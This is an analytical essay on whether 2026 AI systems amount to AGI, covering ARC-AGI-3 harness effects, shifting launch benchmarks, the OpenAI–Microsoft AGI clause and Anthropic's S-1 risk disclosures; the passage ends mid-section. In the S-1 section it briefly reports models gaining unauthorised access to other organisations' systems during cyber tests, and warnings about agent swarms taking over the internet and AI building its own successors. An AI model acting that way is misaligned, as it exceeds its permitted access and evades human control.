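level score = (baseline moves ÷ player's moves)²

A model that takes 20 moves on a level where the baseline is 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, so the last level of a five-level game is worth a third of that game's score. The final score is the average over all the games. Only moves count, so a model isn't penalized for thinking longer before making one.

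The foundation set its baseline by testing members of the public in 90-minute sessions at a testing centre in San Francisco. It paid them roughly $130, plus $5 for each game they solved. About ten people tried each game, once each, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each game, not that every person could solve them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that all ten players solved one public game, but only 2 of 14 solved another.

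The median baseline covers only people who completed a level. The baseline was originally the second-best player's result. ARC Prize switched to the median in the spring of 2026 because a single lucky run could distort the old baseline, and scores rose by about half a percentage point.

A typical person would therefore score well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) uses ARC Prize's gameplay logs to estimate that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI benefits from a low human figure, but the number of people who failed to finish games also suggests that the average is low.

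### Two harnesses

ARC Prize tested Astra on 55 unpublished games and reported two headline results. One run scored 62.7% and cost $26,098, and the other scored 99.9% and cost $18,817. The two runs used different harnesses, the software around a model that sets its tools and its memory between steps and manages its context.

The harness matters because a language model retains no information between requests. Before each move, the harness sends the model the current grid and anything saved from earlier turns. The model generates private reasoning, then a reply containing its move and any notes for later turns.

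The standard harness keeps the model's replies but discards its private thinking. On the next turn, the model has its past moves and notes but has to work out again why it made those moves. According to OpenAI's description in July, the harness also deletes the oldest part of the history once it passes 175,000 characters.

The second harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, changes both. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read. When the history gets too long, it uses compaction, which replaces the history with a summary.

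Keeping the reasoning also saves money, because the model does not have to work out the same rules again. ARC Prize compared the 167 cases that both harnesses solved, counting each game at each reasoning setting as one case. The adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens, the units of text that developers charge for, and finished about 3.7 times faster.

The two headline runs also used different amounts of reasoning. The 62.7% came from the maximum setting and the 99.9% from a lower one:

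| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The small differences between the adapter scores may be luck, since ARC Prize runs each test once and does not average over several attempts.

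With reasoning switched off, Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort in the standard harness. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, concluded that the harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. That was true on this test, but the reason is unclear. If the model did no private reasoning, the adapter had none to preserve, so most of the gap between the two harnesses with reasoning off probably came from how the adapter handles long histories. In the standard harness, Astra also scored twice as high with reasoning off as it did at low effort, perhaps because it did more of its thinking in the visible reply, which that harness keeps. ARC Prize does not explain either result.

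### Astra and Sol on equal terms

OpenAI's launch table put Astra's 99.9% next to Sol's 7.8%. A footnote said Astra had run with two changed settings, but did not say Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW admits that its launch coverage repeated the comparison without the caveat.

On the standard harness, scores rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, an eightfold improvement in about two months. A second comparison is possible with retained reasoning and compaction switched on. When OpenAI tried these settings in July, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

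| Model | Standard harness | With retained reasoning and compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% (unpublished games), 13.3% (public games) | 38.3% (public games) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% (unpublished games) | 99.9% (unpublished games) |

The right-hand column compares different sets of games. ARC Prize called the unpublished games harder in its paper, but calls the public ones harder in its current testing policy. That policy treats a difference of up to 15 points between the two sets as normal, whereas Astra leads Sol by about 60. Sol scored 38.3% with much the same settings, so TNW's headline, which credits the harness and not the model, is only half right.

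### Which score is the fair one?

OpenAI argues that the higher scores measure the product people use. ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, retain reasoning and compact long conversations, and OpenAI trains its models to work that way. Outside developers can switch on the same settings. The human testers could also remember their thinking from the previous move, so the standard harness gives the model a handicap that the testers did not have.

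ARC Prize originally refused to use harnesses for its official scores, because a future AGI should not need "task-specific external handholding". Its paper illustrates the concern with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, which scored 0% on a version of one game without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers at Duke University had built. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

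Retained reasoning and compaction contain no knowledge of the games, and François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, had accepted both before Astra's launch. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but called general-purpose settings fair if every customer can use them. He conceded that scores become harder to compare when each developer uses its own settings, but thought this was acceptable as long as everyone reported the settings and the cost.

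The standard harness is still useful because it gives every developer's model the same conditions and tests whether a model can tell what is worth writing down. ARC Prize now publishes both scores. Astra fell short of the foundation's expectation that an AGI could solve the games with the standard harness.

The higher score is better evidence of whether an AI system has reached human level, because no common definition of AGI requires a system to forget its reasoning after every action. OpenAI was entitled to publish the 99.9% score, but it should not have put it next to a Sol score from a harder set-up.

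### Better than people at the games

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that leading models tend to use about as many moves as people once they have worked out a game's rules. It had expected AI to need many more, even in games it solved.

The records of Astra's play show that it invented a compact shorthand for each game. A note such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" listed the next changes to make to the coloured mechanisms. That looks much more like working out rules than trying moves at random.

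Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. On these games, Astra met the efficiency part of ARC Prize's definition of AGI if efficiency means learning from few moves, but not if it includes cost.

The definition also covers any skill a human can acquire, which is the main reason ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and they always respond to the same action in the same way. The foundation says the games do not capture the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. Mike Knoop, who co-founded ARC Prize with Chollet, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to TNW.

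Before Astra, ARC Prize had treated the gap between people and machines on these games as proof that AGI had not arrived. "We do not yet have AGI," it wrote when it released its human data. "This dataset is the receipt." Astra's score meant the games could no longer serve as that proof, but it did not show that AGI had arrived, because the games test only some of the abilities AGI would need.

### The launch figures that changed

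OpenAI's launch post also had problems with figures unrelated to ARC-AGI-3. The company published the post shortly after 2 p.m. on 3 September, took it down and put it back up later that afternoon. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies and found that several figures had changed. OpenAI first blamed the interruption on a software bug, then on an internet outage. It later said it could not disclose the reason, but that the reason was unrelated to the benchmark figures.

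Some of the changes made Astra look better against other models, and most of the figures have since gone back to where they started:

| Figure | First copy | Later on 3 September | Post as it now stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, internal hallucination test (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Sol, same test | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 87.8% |
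| Sol, same test | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Sol, test on recent software flaws | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |

Other changes helped Anthropic. Two of its models gained between one and two points on a health benchmark, and they kept the gains.

OpenAI told Forlini that scores on most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. It said it had made the changes so the numbers would reflect its best estimates, and that the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy.

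Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, were more suspicious. They said developers can quickly rerun an evaluation under different conditions, and that doing so is "better for their marketing". People in the industry call this "benchmaxxing". They also complained that the system card, the technical document that accompanies a model, gave barely any details of the hallucination test, not even the number of questions.

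That omission makes OpenAI's explanation hard to check. If the test had 200 questions, a fall from 4.2% to 2% would be a fall from about eight mistakes to four, which could easily be chance. With 5,000 questions, it would be a fall from about 210 mistakes to 100, which would be unlikely to be chance.

Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, was not surprised by the changes. He told Forlini that the model, its settings and the grading are typically all still changing in the final days before a launch. He would like companies to say what they changed whenever they revise a score.

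Chen's account fits the evidence better than deliberate inflation does. A company trying to exaggerate is unlikely to have restored the less flattering numbers, and it had little to gain because Astra was ahead in every version of these comparisons. But a competitor's score changed by ten points, which is more than the few points of noise OpenAI described, and OpenAI has not publicly explained the change in any detail.

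OpenAI also changed Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score from 98.6% in the draft it sent to journalists to 99.9% in the published post. The first figure is ARC Prize's result at maximum effort, and the second is the result at high effort. OpenAI states in the post that it reports the best score at any effort level, which probably explains the change.

### What independent tests found

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, was much less impressed on launch day. Its Intelligence Index combines about ten benchmarks into one score. Astra scored 61, the same as Sol and five points below Fable 5.1, according to the company's summary quoted in *GPT-6 Astra* (Willison, 2026). OpenAI's own launch post included nearly identical figures.

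The next day, Artificial Analysis (2026) released a new version of the index. It dropped a saturated science test, added two tests of office work and gave more weight to questions that developers cannot see. Astra moved up to second place, four points ahead of Sol. After Artificial Analysis replaced two more tests, Astra tied with Fable 5.1 for first place at 53, and Sol scored 47.

Within a week, Astra went from level with its predecessor to six points ahead, mostly because the index's contents changed. The company said it had planned these updates for months but had held them back to keep the index stable during recent launches. Astra did well on several of the new tests, so the first result probably understated its progress. The episode also makes it hard to treat any single index score as a measure of general intelligence.

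The individual results were mixed too. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra's hallucination rate on knowledge questions was 51%, down from Sol's 92%. OpenAI's much lower figure of 4.2% seems to come from a different kind of test, which measures how often the model makes false claims about its own capabilities. Astra also improved on long office projects with thousands of source files.

Astra did worse than Sol on a benchmark of economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations, which Artificial Analysis adapted from OpenAI's GDPval dataset. Astra's Elo rating was about 45 points lower, which on the usual scale means judges would prefer Sol's work about 56% of the time. Astra took only 24 steps per task, against 45 for Sol, so the drop may reflect less effort rather than lost ability, but an employer would still have received slightly worse work.

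### The mathematics that followed

The strongest evidence of what AI could do in 2026 came from mathematics, and most of it arrived after the launch. The launch post included two results on prime numbers. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered that limit to 240. Astra helped lower it to 186. Astra also improved part of a bound on unusually large gaps between primes that had stood for more than 80 years.

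On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. This dispute affects how much credit the AI deserves for the idea, but not whether the proof is correct. In November, Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a heavily AI-assisted proof that works without the outside force. Terence Tao described their proof in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*.

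More results followed quickly:

- In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Many other results in computer science had relied on it. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* describes the machine-checked proof. Anthropic published its own refutation, and said in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that a Claude model had found the core algorithm without human input.
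- In November, OpenAI released a proof that multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 steps and no fewer. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, according to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4*.
- On the same day, OpenAI released solutions to what Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimisation, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*.
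- An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis also appeared in November.

In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the model had solved or made progress on only 372 of the approximately 4,000 problems it attempted (roughly 9%), mostly from a single prompt per problem. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after posting them because of a sign error.

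These results look very different from an announcement OpenAI staff made a year earlier. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, wrote on X that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems, questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". His site listed a problem as open if he did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions that others had already published. TechCrunch reported that Demis Hassabis called the episode embarrassing and that Weil deleted the post.

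GPT-5 had done a useful literature search and found sound solutions, but they had already been published. A computer check would not have caught the mistake, since it can confirm that a proof is correct but not that it is new. The 2026 results are much less likely to repeat this mistake because the problems were so famous. Specialists would have known if someone had already settled the Navier–Stokes problem.

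The proofs are evidence about AI in general more than about Astra. Some came from models that OpenAI had not released, and the Navier–Stokes proof took thousands of agents working together, far more than a ChatGPT subscriber gets. When Brockman spoke, OpenAI had published none of the proofs except the results on primes, so the others were not yet part of the public case for an AGI era.

Mathematics may also suit AI unusually well. The ARC-AGI-3 paper argued in the spring that reasoning models do best where they have plenty of background knowledge and an exact way to check answers. Mathematics offers both, while running a company or calming an angry customer does not. The same paper said that models fell short of AGI in large part because they struggled with unfamiliar domains. Astra's performance on the games weakened that argument.

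The comparison with the chess computer Deep Blue is limited because OpenAI and Anthropic build general-purpose models that can also write software and fill in spreadsheets. These models are much closer to general intelligence than Deep Blue was, even if their abilities are uneven.

### From named tasks to a general threshold

By the end of November 2026, AI had clearly made large gains on particular tasks. It could learn small unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Calling this AGI requires the further inference that the system matches people across a broad range of tasks, and OpenAI did not set out an argument for that inference.

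Brockman's example, computer use, gives the "AGI era" claim little support. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer tasks, Astra scored 72.6%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 70.2% and Sol 65.7%, according to OpenAI's launch table. Astra was also much faster than Sol. But if this level of skill marks the start of the AGI era, Anthropic could make almost the same claim for Opus 5.

Testing the economic definition in OpenAI's Charter requires evidence about jobs. Artificial Analysis found that Astra completed every objective without breaking a rule in 41.6% of cases on a benchmark of business workflows across finance, sales and other departments, compared with 32.1% for Fable 5.1. The results don't include scores for human workers, who might not do any better, so they can't show whether Astra outperforms people.

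OpenAI already had a starting point for a suitable test in GDPval, which it built to compare AI with professionals on real work tasks. But the tables in the launch post do not include a GDPval score.

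## What do companies gain or risk by saying that AGI is near?

For almost seven years, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its main backer, attached financial consequences to achieving AGI. Microsoft held commercial rights to OpenAI's technology and would lose them if OpenAI achieved AGI. The companies changed the terms several times before ending the AGI clause's effect in April 2026, and each change altered who would profit from a declaration of AGI.

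### The Microsoft clause

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause's wording to July 2019, when Microsoft first invested in OpenAI. OpenAI needed money for computing power and said it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to get it. It would keep whatever came after AGI, and it also capped the profits its early investors could earn. The columnist Matt Levine later joked that this might end with OpenAI writing the investors a cheque for their capped return, saying "bye" and going back to running the company for humanity.

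At first, Microsoft would have lost most of what it had paid for if OpenAI had declared that it had reached AGI. Only OpenAI could make that declaration, a power Fortune (2025) described as a possible source of leverage. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early. The worry was reasonable, because the definition in OpenAI's Charter is so loose that Microsoft would have struggled to prove a declaration wrong. But OpenAI also had a strong reason to keep Microsoft happy. It built its technology entirely on Microsoft's cloud computing, according to AP's *Microsoft cuts OpenAI revenue share in a fresh step* (2026).

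The companies then tied AGI to a profit figure in an undisclosed 2023 agreement, according to a December 2024 report in The Information that Willison quotes. Under the agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

This threshold had little to do with intelligence. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made about $100 billion in 2024, and nobody took that as proof that Google had built AGI. A system that met the Charter's definition might earn much less than that if competitors had similar systems and prices fell. The threshold protected Microsoft, since OpenAI could not declare AGI until it had systems capable of earning Microsoft's full return.

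OpenAI was a long way from such profits. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites reported 2025 figures of $13.07 billion in revenue and a $20.92 billion operating loss. The phrase "ability to generate" left some room for argument, because a company can always say that its systems could earn the money later, but losses that size would have made the argument awkward.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, and Microsoft received a stake of about 27%. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI did not say who would be on it or what test the panel would use.

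Microsoft now had rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, even after AGI, but a verified declaration of AGI would still have hurt it. OpenAI would have stopped sharing revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, would have lost its exclusive right to offer outside developers access to OpenAI's models. Microsoft would also have lost access to OpenAI's confidential research methods earlier than 2030, when that access was due to end anyway.

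*OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts the share of revenue that OpenAI paid Microsoft at 20 percent. If that applied to all of OpenAI's 2025 revenue, the payments came to about $2.6 billion. OpenAI therefore had a large financial reason to declare AGI. Microsoft had a large financial reason to resist, although as a major shareholder in OpenAI it would have recovered part of whatever OpenAI saved.

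In February 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and partners, the companies said that the definition and the process had not changed. One partner, Amazon, planned to invest $50 billion. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the Amazon deal but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses the company.

On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) said that it would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft kept its licence through 2032, but the licence became non-exclusive. Willison and Directions on Microsoft both concluded that the AGI clause no longer had any effect.

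| Terms | Who could declare AGI | What a declaration would have done |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI alone | Ended Microsoft's commercial rights to the technology |
| 2023, as reported | OpenAI, once its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits | Ended Microsoft's rights, but only with its full return in reach |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, if an expert panel agreed | Ended the revenue share, Azure's exclusivity and access to research methods |
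| April 2026 | The contract no longer depended on it | Nothing |

Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" a little over four months later. With the clause gone, he cannot have been trying to get OpenAI out of its payments. But he could also make the claim in September without a panel of experts having to judge it. Under the October terms, such a statement from OpenAI's president would have raised the question of whether he was declaring AGI, and a panel might have had to answer it.

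The clause seems to have held back OpenAI's formal declarations of AGI more than its talk about AGI. Sam Altman said in December 2025 that "we built AGIs", when the expert-panel terms were in force, and the remark had no contractual effect.

OpenAI also did not put a declaration of AGI to the panel, though doing so could have saved it billions of dollars. It negotiated a cap on its payments instead. Its executives may have doubted that experts would agree with them, or they may have preferred the certainty of a deal to a long dispute with a shareholder.

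### Investors, chips, staff and governments

The AI Now Institute, a research group that campaigns against the concentration of power in the technology industry, argues that the promise of AGI is central to developers' pitch to investors. It says the belief that AGI is always about to arrive keeps money going into chips and data centres. One of its examples is Safe Superintelligence, the start-up of OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. By March 2025 the company was worth $30 billion, though it had no product to sell.

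Larger developers do have products, and their revenue is growing quickly. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45% more than in the previous quarter, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But it has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, which is about twelve years of revenue at that quarter's rate. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) adds that some of these agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand, while Anthropic's customers can cut their own use fairly quickly. The commitments look sensible if AI will soon do a large part of the world's paid work, but reckless if progress is about to slow.

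Nvidia sells chips to most of the competing developers, so it gains as long as they keep trying to build AGI, no matter who gets there first or whether anyone does. Fried reported that OpenAI said it had trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 graphics processors at a single site.

Companies can make the same pitch without using the term AGI. Five days after Brockman's briefing, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, published *The Work Now Within Reach* (2026), which sets out the business case for the company and never mentions AGI. Friar cited more than a billion weekly users, 2.5 million business customers and falling costs. She also wrote that AI "opens a market far beyond the work we do today", a promise about as large as any that Brockman made. The size of the market OpenAI predicts, as well as its use of the word AGI, therefore shows what it is promising investors.

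There is less evidence about recruitment. A researcher with several job offers may well choose the company that seems closest to AGI, and Anthropic lists the loss of key staff among the risks to its business. But talk of enormous power can drive staff away. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reports that one Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning that the leading companies were "gambling with our lives".

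AI Now is at least as worried about governments. It argues that the race to AGI gives officials an excuse to leave today's AI unregulated and a reason to help American companies get ahead. It cites, for example, Eric Schmidt, who played down the climate harm from data centres by arguing that AGI has the best chance of solving climate change. AI Now also points to the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, which failed by its own standards after the US government spent a billion dollars on it, partly out of fear of Japan.

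That is a good reason to ask what a government gets when it pays for progress towards AGI. It is weaker evidence about AI itself, because the systems of 2026 can do a great deal, while the machines of the 1980s could do almost nothing that was promised.

Political attention can also hurt a developer. A government that believes a company is about to build AGI may want to control it. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) lists possible nationalisation among the political risks that Anthropic describes to investors. So far, though, claiming that AGI is near has had few legal consequences in the United States. When OpenAI launched Astra, Brockman said that the US government had reviewed the model and asked for no changes. The review was voluntary and did not amount to advance approval, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman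 says AGI has arrived* (2026).

### What companies tell investors in writing

Before a company first sells shares to the American public, it has to file a registration statement, called an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Investors can sue if the statement gets an important fact wrong or misleads by omission, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. To sue over remarks at a press briefing, they usually have to show intent or recklessness. Courts also tend to dismiss vague optimism as sales talk, so a remark like "It's not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" would be hard to sue over.

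Filings are also slanted, because companies list risks partly to protect themselves legally. A company's lawyers have every reason to include a risk in an S-1 and little reason to leave one out.

Anthropic made its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* public on 26 October 2026. On the cover, the company gives its purpose as the responsible development of "advanced AI" for the long-term benefit of humanity. This wording fits the Amodeis' known dislike of the term AGI and does not commit the company to any threshold.

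In its prospectus, Anthropic comes closest to saying "AGI is near" when it describes its business plan. Mowshowitz reads the core of that plan as "closing the loop", or getting AI systems to design and build their own successors. By his reading, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not manage this. Including such a plan is bolder than declaring AGI would be, because investors will be able to see whether the models are designing and building their successors.

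The risk section of Anthropic's filing takes up 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Mills counts 69,800 words in the section, while Meta's had 15,600 when it went public. The contents are also unusual. Anthropic warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and says that some people at the company share this concern. It also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests.

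Anthropic's leaders have been blunter in public:

| Subject | In public | In the S-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Dario Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25% | AI "could pose" existential risks |
| Loss of control | Amodei warned in September that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that takes over the internet | Increasingly autonomous systems could take harmful actions "at scale without human intervention" |
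| Slowing down | In June the company said the world should keep open the option of a pause | Success depends on building the most capable models, which may improve faster than the safety measures for them |

Mills calls the risk factors in Anthropic's filing the wildest in the history of share offerings. Mowshowitz, who thinks the danger to humanity is real, complains that Anthropic mentions it briefly and in the passive voice, playing it down to sound like a normal company. Both descriptions are fair, since the filing is extreme compared with other companies' filings but mild compared with what Anthropic's own staff say.

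The State of AI, a newsletter, had predicted that Anthropic would struggle to word the risk in its filing. If the company used its researchers' language, lawyers who later sued it could cite the filing as a signed admission. Softer language would contradict the public statements of one of its own safety researchers, Evan Hubinger, who has put the probability that AI kills humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Anthropic named the risk in the filing but did not give a probability.

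The same comparison is not yet possible for OpenAI. The company filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026, when investors valued it at $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Parekh (2026), a former Goldman Sachs analyst, wrote in late October that he expected the listing in 2027. OpenAI's prospectus will have to describe its progress in language its lawyers can defend. If the company still believes it has reached AGI as its Charter defines it, it would be odd to leave out such an important fact about the business.

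### What regulators have done about exaggerated claims

American regulators have punished companies for exaggerating what their AI does, a practice known as AI washing. In March 2024 the SEC announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid $400,000 between them. Delphia had said it used its clients' data to train an AI that picked investments, but the SEC found it had no such system. In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced five cases, including one against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether its output matched a human lawyer's.

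In April 2025 federal prosecutors and the SEC charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. He had raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases. Prosecutors say that the rate of automation was effectively zero and that workers in the Philippines placed the orders by hand.

In all of these cases the company described an existing product, and investigators could check whether it worked as described. It would be much harder to bring a case over "AGI is near", which is a forecast, or over "AGI is here" if the speaker has not defined AGI. The law therefore gives companies a reason to keep the term vague, because a vague claim about AGI mainly risks ridicule, whereas inventing a product feature risks a fine.

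The FTC's 2026 inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI concerns possible violations of consumer protection law, according to the CBS News report *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Nothing in the report suggests that the agency is investigating claims about AGI.

### Are warnings of danger also marketing?

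A company that says its product might end civilisation also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Critics call this "doom marketing", and made the charge loudly in June 2026. Days after Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares, it published *When AI builds itself*, in which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark warned that AI systems might soon build their own successors and that people could lose control of them. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) discussed the post alongside the share offering, and Scientific American reported that critics were unconvinced.

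The post did contain good advertising for Anthropic. Fortune (2026) repeated its claims that Claude now wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic adopted and that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Fortune also described the post as a call for an industry-wide pause, which is stronger than what Anthropic proposed. Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of a slowdown, provided that other developers joined in and somebody could enforce it. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also says in its S-1 that it will not slow down alone.

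A promise to stop developing AGI if everyone else stops requires very little of a company until everyone else agrees. The company may still be sincere, since it might believe both that the technology is dangerous and that dropping out alone would leave the lead to somebody less careful. Because the promise is conditional, it is not evidence of whether the company is sincere.

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter essay, offers better evidence of sincerity. It argues that Anthropic has already suffered real consequences for one of its safety positions. The company refused to let the US military use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass surveillance at home and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a national security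 risk. The courts have since split over the designation, and Nolan reports that Anthropic warns investors in its S-1 that the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases. This shows that the company will risk losing business for a principle. But the principle concerned what customers may do with AI, and a company could hold it without believing that AI might cause human extinction.

AI Now argues that people who warn about existential risk help the industry, whatever they intend, because they describe flawed systems as all-powerful and encourage the US government to treat AI as an arms race with China. On this view, Amodei's 10% to 25% risk estimate and Altman's promises of abundance both help sell AI.

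The argument's weak point is its assumption that the systems are much less capable than the warnings imply. AI Now relied on a survey from early 2025 in which 76% of nearly five hundred AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. That was reasonable at the time, but AI has since settled famous open problems in mathematics. Whether or not that amounts to AGI, the systems' flaws no longer imply that they are weak. AI Now's point about the arms race still holds, because governments can respond badly to a real danger.

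Cyberattack ability is the best test of the charge that developers exaggerate their models' dangers, because outsiders can measure it. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI rated it "critical" for cybersecurity, a level it had never given a model before. The rating means that a model may be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human help. Fried reports that OpenAI slowed the release to do more safety testing and restricted the strongest cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers. If OpenAI was exaggerating the danger, independent testers should have found Astra less dangerous than the company described.

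The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that does not raise money from investors, tested Astra and a later version on simulated attacks. It reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) that the results supported OpenAI's rating for both models. The results show that the company's warning was roughly right in this case, but they do not show how the models would fare against an alert security team, because the simulation had no active defenders.

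In an earlier case, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model could turn flaws in the Firefox browser into a working attack 72% of the time. The test used a copy of the browser without some of its most important defences, and nearly every success relied on the same two bugs, which Firefox's developers have since fixed. Without those bugs, the model fully succeeded 4.4% of the time. Anthropic published the lower figure too, which it would not have done if it only wanted to advertise the model, but quoting only the 72% greatly exaggerates the model's ability.

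A warning can be both accurate and good for business, and the cyberattack rating probably was. But a correct rating for cyberattack risk does little to support a forecast of extinction, for which no comparable test exists.

Mowshowitz found that Anthropic's warnings were less vivid in its prospectus, which it wrote for investors, than elsewhere. This is further evidence against the idea that warnings are mainly a pitch to investors. Warnings may still impress customers, recruits or officials, but Anthropic evidently did not think that a more frightening prospectus would sell more shares. It also told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident, which is hard to read as a boast.

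### What an interest proves

Critics are right that developers gain from claims about AGI, and the amounts are large enough to influence honest people. An executive who has spent ten years and billions of dollars of other people's money on building AGI will find it easy to believe that it is close. This incentive is a reason to check the claim, but it does not show that the claim is false or insincere. Drug companies also profit from saying that their drugs work, and regulators respond by requiring trials rather than assuming that the drugs are useless.

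Sceptical claims need the same scrutiny, because some of the people who make them also have money at stake. In February 2025, Satya Nadella of Microsoft dismissed self-declared AGI milestones and said that the real benchmark would be a world economy growing at 10 percent. No economy of that size has grown so fast, which makes this one of the hardest tests proposed. At the time, Microsoft stood to lose its rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, so it had an interest in a hard test. Nadella may still have been right to ask for evidence of growth.

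## Do announcements of AGI change what people expect?

A claim that AGI is near can bring a company money or political favour only if it changes what investors, officials or customers expect. Sociologists have studied promises about new technology since at least the early 1990s, and economists have recently looked in bond prices for signs that expectations about AI are changing.

### How a promise turns into an obligation

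The sociology of expectations studies how forecasts about a technology affect people before anyone knows whether the forecasts are right. In *Promising technology*, Van Lente (1993) argued that people turn promises about a technology into requirements. One of his examples was the worldwide race to develop high-definition television.

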